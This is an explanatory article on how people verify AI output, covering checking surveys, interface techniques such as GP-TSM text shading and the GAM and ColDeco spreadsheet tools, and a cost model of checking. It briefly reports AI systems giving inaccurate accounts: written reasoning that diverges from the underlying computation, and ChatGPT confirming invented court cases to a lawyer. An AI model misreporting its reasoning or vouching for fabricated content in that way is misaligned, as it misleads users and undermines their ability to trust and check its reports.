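# How people can check whether an AI's output fits their own needs and values

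## Why checking an AI's output is hard for the person who asked for it

People ask AI systems for summaries, calculations, advice, and finished work such as programs or reports. The person asking is usually an end user, someone who uses the system for their own task and did not build it. That person has to verify the output, which means checking whether it is correct, suits their situation, and is acceptable by their own values and preferences. End users often lack the time or expertise to redo the work and compare, so researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, design interfaces that make verification easier.

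Most people know they should check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, about 75% reported checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how good the checks are. In a survey of university students, *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% endorsed verifying AI output, but the students reported less growth in their ability to judge whether an output was accurate. One student who consulted authoritative sources still said "my judgment is not yet that strong".

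### Asking for an outcome

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) uses the request "Write me a to-do app", typed into a coding assistant, to show how computer use has changed. In older software, the user tells the program which operations to perform, such as deleting a word, drawing a line or opening a page. With an AI system, the user describes the outcome and the system works out the operations. The to-do request leaves open the programming language, the devices the app should run on and nearly all of its features, so the system has to decide them. Anything the system decides in producing the output, including what to leave out, is an AI choice. The user made none of these choices and may not know there were any to make.

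The usual terms for the user's side of this problem come from the design researcher Donald Norman, who in 1988 described two gulfs that a person has to cross when using a system. The gulf of execution is the problem of working out what input will achieve a goal, such as which key or menu will delete a word. The gulf of evaluation is the problem of understanding what state the system is now in, such as whether the word has gone and whether anything else went with it. In a word processor the gulf of evaluation is narrow, because the user picked the operation, knows what it should do and can see the page. It is wider for someone who asks an AI for an outcome, because they have only the result to judge by, and it may be hundreds of lines long.

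Terry and colleagues divide the problem into three objectives. Specification alignment is agreement on what the system should produce. Before writing anything, the assistant might state that it will build an app in JavaScript and HTML in which the user can add and delete items, and a user who wanted due dates can object. Process alignment is agreement on how the system should produce it, for instance which code libraries and which coding style it will use. Evaluation alignment means designing the model or the interface so that the user can verify and understand the output. The assistant could run the finished app in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, or put explanatory comments in the code. (Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, applies the same term to interfaces for people who judge outputs in order to train a model; here the judge is the person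 who wanted the app.)

Even when a request is well specified, the user still has to check the output. An assistant can restate the request perfectly and then write a delete button that removes the wrong task. Users also often settle the details of a request late. Terry and colleagues point out that when mistakes do little harm, it can be quicker to generate something and correct it than to agree on every detail first, though they would have the user confirm the plan beforehand if an action is costly, unsafe or impossible to undo. Users who generate first work out what they wanted while looking at the output, so checking it carefully matters more.

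Designers have nonetheless given more attention to helping people instruct an AI than to helping them evaluate its output. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), a study of people developing software with AI, lists many aids to execution, including prompt libraries, templates and sketch input, but far fewer for evaluation. Some participants learned mid-task how to express a constraint to the system, but none learned mid-task how to evaluate the result. One could not work out from the available files what the project had contained when it last worked. These cases show people getting stuck after they had prompted the system successfully, but they cannot show how common the difficulty is.

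### Verifying, understanding and explaining

Terry and colleagues distinguish two levels of evaluation alignment. Verification support helps the user check that the output meets their objective, while comprehension support helps them understand the output, which is a much stronger requirement. For code, they suggest comments, a plain-language explanation, a diagram of the program's structure, and a sandbox where the user can watch it run. The sandbox is mainly verification support. A person who cannot read code can add a task, delete it, and close and reopen the app to see whether it does what they wanted, without understanding how it works. The other aids mainly support comprehension, which the user will need if they want to change the app or trust it in situations they haven't tried.

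Some kinds of output are much harder to verify than others. A glance is often enough for an image. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct, but the owner of a to-do app cares about only a handful of behaviours and can try them. A mathematical proof is harder to check because a partial check does not settle whether it is correct. Twelve referees worked for four years on a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim about the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify it. Some outputs are also hard to understand. The Go-playing program AlphaGo's now famous Move 37 surprised experts, who saw that it was excellent only after detailed analysis. Terry and colleagues suspect that for sufficiently capable systems, users may never be able to close this gap in understanding completely.

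An explanation of why the model produced its output is different from both kinds of support. Suppose the coding assistant reports that it chose a plain list layout because most to-do apps have one. That explanation may be false, and even if it is true, the user still does not know whether the delete button works. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) cite evidence that a model's written reasoning can diverge from the computation behind the output, and they do not accept such justifications as proof that the model followed an acceptable procedure. Terry and colleagues, however, think that visible reasoning steps can help a user assess a result, much as a pupil's working helps a teacher, so the distinction between explanation and support is not sharp. Experiments can test whether explanations help people catch errors.

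### Three ways an output can fail its user

*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) sorts the AI choices that go wrong into objective errors, outputs that are inappropriate for the context, and options that the user dislikes. The to-do app could fail in any of these ways. If its delete button removes the wrong task, that is an error anyone could confirm. If it keeps the tasks on one device and its owner moves between a phone and a laptop, the app works as written but doesn't suit how the owner uses it. If it plays a cheerful sound for every finished task, some people will enjoy the sound and others will want to remove it.

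An answer that is safe for many people can be unsafe for the person who asked. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) put general questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An AI judge, a language model that scores other models' outputs, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a specific invented person whose profile it could read. For the most vulnerable profiles, the score dropped from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), although the answers were the same. One profile described a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia who asks how someone might lose weight without a gym. The answer, which would be sensible for many adults, recommended regular weighing and eating less, and mentioned a history of disordered eating only at the end.

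The method may have produced part of that drop, because Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the judge against human ratings, and their instructions allowed it to score highly vulnerable users a point lower than the scoring rules otherwise implied. The anorexia case shows the problem without relying on a score, but another of their worked cases is less clear. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt and no savings asks what to do with a small inheritance, and the answer tells him to start by putting the money in a savings account. With card interest above 20% and savings interest around 4%, he loses money for as long as it stays there. But the next step in the same answer is to pay off high-interest debt, so the harm depends on whether he reads that far and how soon he acts on it.

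To test whether users could avoid the problem by saying more about themselves, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They chose either facts that users said they were likely to disclose or facts that professionals considered relevant to safety. Neither approach fully closed the gap. The user still has some of the information that determines whether an answer is suitable, and can apply it only after seeing the answer.

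A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them, doesn't include those facts either. If its tasks resemble the user's own, the score gives a rough first guess at how often to expect objective errors. But no answer key for unsuitable or disliked outputs holds for everybody, and an average score also hides which users are affected by the failures. A system that fails every user one time in ten and a system that fails one user in ten every time both score 90%. Mondal and Bhardwaj call this distributional concealment, one of three recurring faults they identify across 28 documented deployments. Their list includes only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often a good score misleads. They want evaluators to report results for each combination of user, goal and context, and to measure the change in what the person can do, either with and without the system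 or before and after using it. A novice programmer would learn more from those results than from an overall average, but results from similar users still can't settle whether this particular person can live with the cheerful sound.

### Reliance and the cost of a check

Nobody checks everything an AI produces, so users take some of it on trust. Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 work on the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Researchers have studied underreliance less, though *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm. A user who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that this user is merely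 complying, not telling right outputs from wrong ones. A high acceptance rate, the share of AI outputs that users judge correct or adopt, therefore means little unless we know how many of those outputs were right.

Whether people check an output depends heavily on their mental model of performance, meaning where they believe the system succeeds and fails. People who use opaque systems tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with simplified folk theories, according to research reviewed in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026). Kelley and colleagues found a few of these theories in their survey. One respondent did not check because "I trust it because it has access to the entire internet". Another checked at first but felt less need to as they gained experience and came to trust the system.

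A small cost model shows how such beliefs combine with the effort of checking. It is an illustration with invented numbers. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where

- p is the chance that the output contains an error,
- d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one,
- L is the loss that the user avoids by finding it,
- c is the cost of the check.

Suppose one in ten of an AI's outputs contains an error, a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an undetected error takes two hours to repair. Checking then saves an average of 0.10 × 0.8 × 120 = 9.6 minutes of repair per output, which is more than the five minutes it takes. A user who believes that only one output in fifty contains an error would expect to save 1.9 minutes, and so would skip the check. That is reasonable given their belief, but because the actual error rate is one in ten, they lose an average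 of 4.6 minutes per output.

Correcting the user's estimate of p would change that decision, because any estimate above about 5.2% makes the five-minute check look worthwhile. Shortening the check would also work. If it took one minute, even the overconfident user would do it, because they expect it to save 1.9 minutes. Users can also overestimate the chance of an error. Someone who puts it at 30% expects to save 28.8 minutes and would spend 20 minutes on a check that really saves 9.6.

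The quality of a check matters as much as the time it takes. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the saving falls to 4.8 minutes, and checking is not worth the time even for a user with perfectly accurate beliefs. The students who endorsed verification but doubted their own judgement may be in this position. The time a check takes, c, depends partly on the task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, contrasts extracting fields from documents, where checking takes much less work than doing the task, with judgement-heavy tasks, where checking takes nearly as much work as deciding and the tool is not worth using. The same check can also take some people longer than others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists intermittent connectivity, expensive mobile data and paywalled sources among the things that slow verification in poorer settings.

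The formula ignores the harm done when a check leads someone to reject a correct output, and it measures every loss in minutes, though some losses are not of time. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a fuller version, in which a worker chooses whether to delegate a task and how hard to check the result. The value of checking has a similar formula: the chance of an AI error, times the chance of detecting it, times the value of redoing the task, minus the effort of checking. In the model, a worker who is slow at the task and poor at spotting errors serves their own interests best by delegating and not checking at all. Overestimating the AI's success rate widens the range of workers whose output gets worse from the employer's point of view.

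The model is theoretical, but Huang and colleagues also fit it to one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. They estimate that checking took up about nine-tenths of the clinician's time when working with the AI and caught only 9% of its errors. The 9% is weak evidence because it depends on one extra correct case out of 38, but the example shows how someone could put a lot of effort into a check with a low d.

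How likely an output is to be wrong also varies from one output to the next, and many people try to judge this from the output. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered the question about checking said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues worry about this habit because it fails when the only errors are hard to spot. Glassman and colleagues give the example of a summary that leaves out the one detail its reader needed. Such a summary may contain nothing that looks suspicious.

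## Reading summaries and search answers without missing what matters

Search answers can omit a crucial detail in the same way. Elena Glassman of Harvard University and her colleagues describe a search she made. She vaguely remembered that older mothers were more likely to have twins, and typed "fraternal twins probability with maternal age" into Google. An AI-written answer at the top of the page cited the website BabyCenter for twin rates of 6.9%, 6.8%, 5.1% and 5.9% in different age groups, all 35 or older. It cited another website for the claim that women 30 or older are more likely to conceive twins, and gave a plausible reason. The rates seemed high to her, but the answer had sources, was consistent and matched what she remembered.

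Further down the page, Google's "People Also Ask" box gave a shorter answer with the same figures. Both answers had taken the figures from the same website, so the second did not independently confirm the first. Glassman clicked the link in the box, which opened the source page at the quoted passage and highlighted it. Nearby, she found two facts that the answers had left out. The figures covered only women who had used assisted reproductive technology, such as IVF, where clinics quite often transfer several embryos at once. The page also gave a rate for women under 35, which was higher than the rates for the older groups, so twins did not become more common with age among these patients.

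Google had quoted the figures correctly, but a reader would draw the wrong conclusion from them. A reader who sees no rate for younger women will guess one, probably a low one, since most people don't meet many twins. That guess will then fit the pattern the reader expected. Older women who conceive without treatment may well have twins more often than younger women do, but these figures don't show how often.

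Another of her searches went better. When she looked up "folate daily for pregnancy", Google showed extracts from two websites, and one recommended ten times as much as the other. She opened both pages to find out why. The lower dose, 400 micrograms, was a recommendation from 1992, and the higher one applied only to pregnancies at increased risk of a neural tube defect, a malformation of the brain or spinal cord. Glassman had not known that the recommended dose depended on risk, so she could not have asked about it. In both searches Google left out a condition needed to interpret the numbers, but only the folate results showed a sign that something was missing. This was partly luck, because if both extracts had given the 1992 dose, she would have had no reason to look further.

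### Noticing a choice and judging it

Glassman and colleagues call an interface AI-resilient if it helps people cope with AI choices that are wrong, or wrong for them. It has to let users notice such a choice and give them enough context to judge it. Earlier design guidelines called for making an AI's mistakes easy to dismiss or correct, but users can't correct a mistake they haven't noticed. Ideally, noticing and judging should take hardly any extra effort. The twins search linked to its source but fell short of this ideal, because Glassman had to be curious enough to click the link and then read beyond the highlighted text.

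A user has enough context when they could form a well-informed opinion independently of the AI. In the twins search, one sentence about assisted reproduction would have been enough for Glassman to see that the figures did not answer her question. An explanation of why the system picked that passage would not have helped. Glassman and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, under which context is sufficient only if no further information would change the user's mind. Users can rarely tell whether their context meets this standard. Glassman may have missed other relevant details on the page, and she would have had to read all of it to be sure.

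A designer might add a second AI to point out what the first one left out. This could catch some omissions, but the user would have to check the second AI's choices too. An uncertainty display also leaves some checking to the user, because it gives no warning when the system is confident in a wrong answer.

People can miss an AI's choices for several reasons. Some choices are invisible. A spam filter that removes a wanted message leaves no trace in the inbox, and a summary doesn't show where it left out a detail. Other choices are on the screen but easy to miss, as in the experiment in which many people watching students pass a ball failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk among them. Users may also notice a change without understanding it. If a map of documents rearranges itself, they see the dots move but must remember the old layout to work out what changed. Some choices don't look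 like choices because the system always makes them the same way or presents the result as fact. Sometimes people know about a choice but don't bother to think about it, as with updated terms and conditions.

These problems need different remedies. Showing the omitted text reveals a choice the reader couldn't see, but it also gives the reader more text in which to overlook something. It doesn't help much with a choice that looks like plain fact, because the user needs to see an alternative. The twins answer had that problem too, because its age groups started at 35 and nothing suggested that they could have started lower. Researchers have built one kind of interface that keeps omitted text in view and another that shows alternatives.

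### Fading details instead of deleting them

Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024), in *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*, keep the entire original on the screen and change only how dark each word is. They call the method grammar-preserving text saliency modulation, or GP-TSM. It repeatedly shortens each paragraph behind the scenes, then uses the results to decide which words to fade:

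1. The program gives the language model GPT-4 a paragraph and asks it to delete words or phrases that add little to the meaning. The model has to keep the text readable and must not add or change any words. The program makes this request eight times.
2. The program undoes any additions or substitutions that the model made anyway.
3. It scores each of the eight versions from 0 to 1 on four measures and averages them. The measures are similarity in meaning to the original paragraph, closeness to a target length of 85% of the previous version, how little the model rephrased, and grammar.
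4. The version with the best average becomes the input for the next round. The process stops when none of the eight attempts deletes anything.

Words that the model deleted in the first round appear in the lightest grey, words deleted in later rounds appear in darker greys, and words that it never deleted stay black. If every round met the target of keeping 85% of the text, four rounds would leave about 52% in black (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). Even the lightest grey has to be dark enough to read. Because of the grammar requirement, people can read only the black words, or everything above a certain darkness, and still get complete sentences.

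Suppose a web page contains this invented sentence: "Among women who used assisted reproduction, about 7% of births were twins, according to clinic records." The first round might delete "according to clinic records" and the second "Among women who used assisted reproduction". The black text would then read "about 7% of births were twins", which is as misleading as the answer Glassman got from Google. But the condition that corrects it would still appear in grey directly before the claim, where a reader who wonders about the figure can easily see it.

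Gu and colleagues process one paragraph at a time for a related reason. If the model worked on a whole document, it would fade some of the author's ideas, and a reader who disagreed with which ideas it faded might switch the shading off.

### What GP-TSM does for readers

For their main test of GP-TSM, Gu and colleagues recruited 18 people, nearly all under 35, through university mailing lists. Each read three passages of about 450 words from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, and answered four comprehension questions per passage. One passage was in plain text, one used GP-TSM, and one used an older idea, shading words by frequency so that common words are lighter.

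Participants scored significantly higher with GP-TSM than with plain text, and they finished in 8 minutes 7 seconds on average instead of 9 minutes 15 seconds. They scored significantly lower with word-frequency shading than with plain text, and took about nine and a half minutes. The two kinds of shading faded a similar proportion of the words, so the benefit of GP-TSM must come from which words it fades. Grammar also seems to matter. When participants compared GP-TSM with a version that ignored grammar, 15 of the 18 saw a difference, and all 15 preferred GP-TSM.

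This is a promising early result for reading comprehension, but it is weak evidence about whether readers notice bad AI choices. Gu and colleagues did not add misleading shading to see whether readers would catch it, and they did not compare GP-TSM with an ordinary AI summary. Only one participant is known to have noticed a bad choice, complaining that grey transition words made the logic harder to follow, and nobody knows how many poor choices the others missed. The GRE questions also have the same right answers for everyone, so they don't test the main worry about summaries, which is that they leave out something that matters to a particular reader.

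An earlier study by Gu and colleagues, also with 18 people, gives another reason to doubt that exam scores measure resilience. A human picked and corrected the model's deletions, and one version had a slider that could hide the grey words completely, which an AI-resilient interface should not do. Participants using the slider got about 0.75 more of the four questions right than they did with plain text. With the version without the slider, the gain was about 0.5 and was not statistically significant. The two versions did not differ significantly from each other. Hiding text therefore did no measurable harm on these questions, but a reader who needed a hidden detail could easily have missed it.

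Shading also affects where people look. Gu, Raymond and colleagues (2024) recorded the eye movements of 24 college students for *Why Do Skimmers Perform Better with Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation (GP-TSM)?* The students skipped 44% of the words in the lightest grey, but 28% of the same words when they appeared in plain text. On average, they looked at each black word for 304 milliseconds and each of the lightest words for 184. The trend in viewing time across the five shades was statistically significant, while the trend in skipping narrowly missed significance. Students answered slightly more comprehension questions correctly with GP-TSM, averaging 0.71 out of two compared with 0.62 without it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

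If the model wrongly fades an important phrase, readers are less likely to read it than they would be without the model's help. In the invented sentence about twins, "Among women who used assisted reproduction" would be legible, but many skimmers would miss it. The students still often looked at grey words such as "however" and "therefore", at parts of any long grey stretch, and at the beginnings and ends of paragraphs. Those habits would help with a faded paragraph opening, but they offer less protection when the important phrase is a short one in the middle of a paragraph.

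GP-TSM did less well in a later test. In *Desirable Unfamiliarity*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 20 university students to dictate social media posts of 250 to 300 words and then review the transcripts. The displays included a simplified GP-TSM with only two levels of emphasis, a version with keywords in bold, and an AI summary. The bold keywords guided the students' reading better than GP-TSM did. The students preferred the summary, and while reading it they jumped back to an earlier word in the line about 8.5 times on average, compared with 15 for the plain transcript.

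These students, though, had just spoken the text themselves, so they could tell whether the summary was faithful, and it kept about 80% of the original length. Someone reading a summary of an unfamiliar document doesn't have that context. The students' preference for summaries therefore fits Glassman and colleagues' account, in which a summary is risky because its reader usually cannot judge what it left out.

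### Showing many outputs so that differences stand out

The folate search worked because Glassman saw two answers that disagreed. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface that shows dozens of outputs side by side to make such differences easier to find. The paper draws on Variation Theory, a theory of learning which holds that people notice a feature when they see it vary. For example, a person who had only ever seen one colour would have no concept of colour. Similarly, people tend to accept a single folate dose as fact until they see a different one and wonder what the dose depends on.

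Fifty similar outputs are hard to compare by reading them one after another. Gero and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm, positional diction clustering, that groups sentences from different outputs if they use similar words and appear at similar points. One layout places the outputs in a grid and highlights each group in its own colour. Another lists each group's sentences and greys out words that repeat the line above. A sentence with no counterpart stays on its own, so a point that only one output makes is easier to spot.

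Twenty-four graduate students tested the interface and also used an ordinary scrolling list for comparison. In one task, they chose and edited one of nine AI-written versions of an email. The interface made no significant difference to how long they took or how willing they were to send the result, and some found nine emails at once overwhelming. In the other task, they listed differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4, and found significantly more with the new interface. They also worked longer with it, 9.7 minutes compared with 8.8, so part of the gain may have come from persistence. Neither task required them to check whether an answer was true.

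Gero and colleagues also watched people use the interface for their own work. A participant developing prompts for journalistic feedback found that her prompt failed once in 50 outputs, which mattered because she wanted to build it into a web application. A participant working on trademark law found that sentences were hard to interpret outside their original context. Another participant generated poems and stories, which varied too much for the algorithm to group.

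How many outputs a user needs to see depends on how often the relevant detail appears. If each output mentions it with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n outputs mentions it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a detail appears in one output in ten, the chance of seeing it at least once is 19% with two outputs, 61% with nine and over 99% with fifty. The user still has to find it among the fifty, and grouping the outputs helps with that. But if the system always leaves the detail out, no number of outputs will reveal it. Agreement among outputs from one model also proves little, because they come from the same training data and may rely on the same source, as the two twins answers did.

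A user who sees that sources disagree knows there is a choice to examine, but not which option is right. Glassman saw from the results page that the folate doses differed, but she still had to open both sources to learn which dose applied to her.

More recent systems organise the comparison further. *Open Response Explorer* (2026) describes AbstractExplorer, which helps people read many scientific abstracts closely by highlighting the role of each part and lining up passages with a similar structure. *Evalet* (2025) takes fragments from many outputs, identifies what each one does with respect to a given criterion, and maps these functions instead of showing whole texts. This lets a person survey more outputs, but they also have to be able to notice and judge how the system chose and interpreted the fragments.

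### When the full text is too much to show

GP-TSM cut the time people took on the GRE task, including answering questions, by about 12%. If the same proportion held for a report that takes an hour to read, it would save about seven minutes. A reader who asks for a summary because they have only five minutes would still need the summary. GP-TSM would be more useful to them for checking the summary against the original, because it could make that check somewhat quicker.

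Large collections of documents are harder still. People often explore them with a scatter plot in which each dot is a document and nearby dots are documents that the software rates as similar. Users can read any document by hovering over its dot, which Glassman and colleagues compare to the card game in which players turn over one card at a time and try to remember where the matching card was. Nobody can keep enough documents in mind to notice that the software has separated two that belong together for the user's purpose. Gero and colleagues' interface shows full texts, but they designed it for tens to hundreds of outputs, and many collections are far larger.

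One way round this is to show only what a choice changes. Glassman and colleagues cite a 2015 film recommender by Harper and colleagues that let users adjust the formula behind their recommendations and see which films each adjustment added or removed. Users did not have to look through the whole catalogue to see the effect, and they significantly preferred the resulting recommendations. However, the method shows only the effects of adjustments that users think to make, so it won't show them a film that those adjustments neither add nor remove.

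Glassman and colleagues concede that some tasks may not suit their approach, or may need very different inputs and outputs. Extra context takes effort to read, and if there is too much of it, people will stop using the interface. Even seeing everything may not be enough to catch mistakes. A programmer can see every line that a coding assistant writes and still accept a faulty suggestion because it looks plausible at a glance. A person who doesn't know the source language will struggle to find mistakes in a translation even with the original text beside it, although word-by-word glosses could help. Someone who has never learned to read code has the same difficulty with a program.

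## Checking spreadsheet calculations and data analyses without reading code

When an AI tool calculates something for a spreadsheet user, it writes a short program, runs it and puts the results in the sheet. Many users could not judge the program even if they saw it. But they usually know their own data, and they can often tell whether a calculation makes sense if they see it described in ordinary words or worked out on a few rows. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft published two tools that rely on this ability, along with a general account of tools for checking AI output.

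### Tools for checking as well as prompting

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit as the user's evaluation of an AI's response, and a co-audit as any audit in which a tool helps the user. The tool doesn't have to use AI, so an ordinary spreadsheet debugger counts if someone uses it to check an AI-written formula. Scoring a model on a benchmark doesn't count, because co-audit concerns a single output and the person who asked for it.

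In this account, people work with an AI in a cycle of prompt, response and audit. Prompt-writing aids help with the first step and co-audit tools with the last. The user may be satisfied after the audit, or may find a mistake, meaning any part of the response that does not match what they intended. They may also realise that they intended the wrong thing. After finding either problem, they often have to write another prompt, so a co-audit tool should also help them decide what to change.

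Gordon and colleagues list ten design principles from a one-day workshop at Microsoft and later discussions. Four are about guiding the user's attention: designers should cite reliable sources, point out the parts most likely to be wrong, link parts of the output to the matching parts of the request or source document, and use visuals as well as text. The others include letting the user choose between several outputs, teaching the user to write better prompts, bringing in a second person to check, and reusing tools made for checking human work.

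Another principle is not to rely only on the model to check itself. Gordon and colleagues cite a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real. It said they were, the lawyer filed them, and a judge fined the lawyer because the cases were invented. The last principle is that a tool should be worth the time its users spend on it each week.

The list is preliminary, and Gordon and colleagues did not test it. They also warn that people may treat a completed check as a guarantee, or skip checking if the tool requires too much effort.

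### Turning the code back into plain steps

One of the two spreadsheet tools uses a method called grounded abstraction matching, or GAM. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, designed it for people who know what they want but not how to phrase it so that the system writes the right code. It works as follows:

1. The user types a request. In the paper's example, a journalist with a table of astronauts types "calculate average mission length".
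2. Codex, a code-writing language model from OpenAI, turns the request into a short program in the language Python. The tool runs the program and shows the result, but not the code.
3. A separate program translates the code into numbered steps in plain English.
4. The user edits any step that looks wrong. The tool joins the steps into a new request and the process starts again.

The translation in step 3 uses fixed rules and no language model. The rules depend on the type of data, so where the code selects item 0, the user may read "first letter" or "first word". Because the steps come directly from the code that ran, they are more dependable than a model's explanation of its own reasoning.

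In the astronaut example, the steps showed that the program had divided each person's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appeared in their list of missions. STS was the label for Space Shuttle flights, so anyone who had flown only on other spacecraft got an empty cell. The journalist noticed the empty cells, read the steps to find out why, and changed the rule to count the commas in the list and add one.

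The error would have been harder to catch in another row of the same table. Joseph Acaba had spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, only one of them labelled STS. The faulty program would give him an average of 3,307 hours per mission, when the right answer is 1,653.5. The number doesn't look wrong, but anyone who reads "count 'STS'" and knows there were other kinds of mission can see the problem.

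The steps must also work as a request to the system, or editing them would be pointless. When Liu and colleagues sent unedited steps back through the system, they got the same output about 85% of the time, so a user could get a different result about one time in seven without changing anything.

Liu and colleagues tested GAM with 24 people, most of whom had some experience of both formulas and programming. Half used GAM, and the other half used a version that instead advised them to break the task into steps, say what type of result they expected and avoid terms that required background knowledge. Everyone completed all three tasks, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took or how many requests they made.

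Participants with and without GAM differed in how they recovered from failures. When asked to mark houses that met three conditions, the model often applied only one or two of them. People using GAM were more likely to recognise a partial answer and build on it, while the others tended to discard it. Another task asked how many Super Bowls the city of New Orleans had won, and the model sometimes counted games played there instead. One participant using GAM reported immediately seeing that the program had used the "Host City" column and redirecting it to "Winner".

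This is useful evidence about repairing errors, but it doesn't show much about how many errors people would miss. The tables had only about 25 rows, so participants could check many results by eye. They also decided for themselves when a task was finished.

### Showing the calculation on the user's own rows

A description can sound right even when the program makes mistakes on particular data. Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues (2023) therefore built the second tool, ColDeco, an Excel add-in presented in *COLDECO*. It keeps plain-language descriptions like those in GAM and adds two ways to see what the program does to the table.

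The first is a set of helper columns, which show the intermediate results of a calculation. Suppose a program makes a column of initials from people's first, middle and last names. When the user clicks to expand the column, ColDeco adds one column with the first two initials and another with the last. A second click separates the first two. In the row for William Smith, who has no middle name, the user can then see that the empty middle initial has made the whole result empty.

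The second is a set of summary rows. ColDeco splits the calculation into all its parts in the background and labels every value in each row by a few properties, such as whether it is missing, blank, true or positive. If a text column has at most three different values, the label also records which one the row contains. Rows with the same labels in every column form a group, and ColDeco shows one example from each group, along with the group's size. In the table of names, nine people have a middle name and two do not, so the user sees two examples instead of eleven rows. The reduction is much greater in a table with thousands of rows.

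### A payroll formula checked both ways

An invented example shows how the two methods differ. A café manager has a table of shifts, with times on the 24-hour clock, and asks an AI tool to add a column for each shift's pay. The program subtracts the start time from the end time and multiplies by the hourly rate. The manager sees every column below except the last.

| Worker | Start | End | Hourly rate | Calculated pay | Pay owed |
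|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 17 | $15 | $120 | $120 |
| Ben | 10 | 14 | $15 | $60 | $60 |
| Carla | 22 | 6 | $15 | −$240 | $120 |
| Dev | 8 | 20 | $15 | $180 | $210 |

Carla worked overnight, so the program calculated her shift as 6 − 22 = −16 hours. GAM would describe the program roughly as "create column Pay" and "column End minus column Start, multiplied by column Hourly rate". Both steps sound right. The description would help a manager understand Carla's negative pay after noticing it, but the manager could easily scroll past her row in a sheet of 400 shifts.

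ColDeco would put Carla in a separate group, because her pay is not positive, and show her row next to an example from the other group. The manager could then expand the Pay column, see the −16, and tell that the fault was in the subtraction. ColDeco also labels the intermediate values, so it would still separate Carla's row if the program had dropped the minus sign at the end and given her a plausible $240.

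ColDeco is therefore the method that exposes this fault, but it offers no way to repair it. In GAM, the manager could edit the second step to add 24 hours when a shift ends the next day. GAM works better for finding the fault in the astronaut example because its plain-language step reveals it. ColDeco's grouping would not single out Acaba, since his mission count and average are both positive, as they are in many correct rows.

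A separate group can also appear when there is no error. A shift that starts at midnight, entered as 0, would get its own group because 0 is not positive, even if the pay was right.

The café pays time and a half after eight hours, but the manager forgot to say so. Neither method would expose the resulting error in Dev's pay, because the steps describe the program accurately and Dev's values have the same labels as Ana's and Ben's.

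### How well people found faults with ColDeco

Ferdowsi and colleagues asked 24 spreadsheet users, 18 of them at least moderately experienced programmers, to judge four AI-written calculations. Two were correct, and two mishandled a few rows. Participants had seven minutes for each calculation. They could always see the descriptions and summary rows, but they had helper columns for only half the tasks.

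When the calculation was correct, 43 of the 48 judgements were right. When it was faulty, only 20 of 48 were right, 12 were wrong, and participants ran out of time on the other 16. The faulty calculations are the better test, because someone who accepted everything would have been right about every correct one.

Ferdowsi and colleagues nevertheless tentatively concluded that users can diagnose AI-written calculations with ColDeco if they have enough time. More time would surely have helped, but even if all 16 unfinished judgements had been right, a quarter of the judgements on faulty calculations would still have been wrong. The participants also had more coding experience than most people who would need such a tool.

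Helper columns did not significantly improve the results. On one faulty task, six people with helper columns and three without them gave a wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. The fault was in the last of a chain of conditions, and participants had to expand the calculation four times to reach it. ColDeco's summary rows came with no explanation of what distinguished one group from another, and one participant said, "I still don't know what it means." People became more positive about the feature with practice.

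Participants rated both features above four out of five for usefulness, although they had missed many of the faults. Nobody did the tasks without ColDeco, so the study can't show whether the tool as a whole made faults easier to find.

### How people check analyses in practice

People with more training have other ways to check. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) describes data analysts who often made quick sanity checks on the data. To verify an analysis, they also had to understand how the AI had grouped the data and what it had summed, averaged or counted within each group. This often required experience with data analysis, which is a problem for users who turn to an AI because they lack it.

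Even people who write code often rely on weak checks. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorts roughly 500 accounts of how scientists check AI-written code. About 53% described running the code to see whether it worked without errors, or said only that they had tested it. About 23% looked at the output, 19% read the code, and 3% used a test suite, which is a set of automatic checks with known right answers. The accounts describe what people did, but don't measure what they caught. The café's payroll program would pass the most common check because it runs without errors, even though it calculates Carla's pay as −$240.

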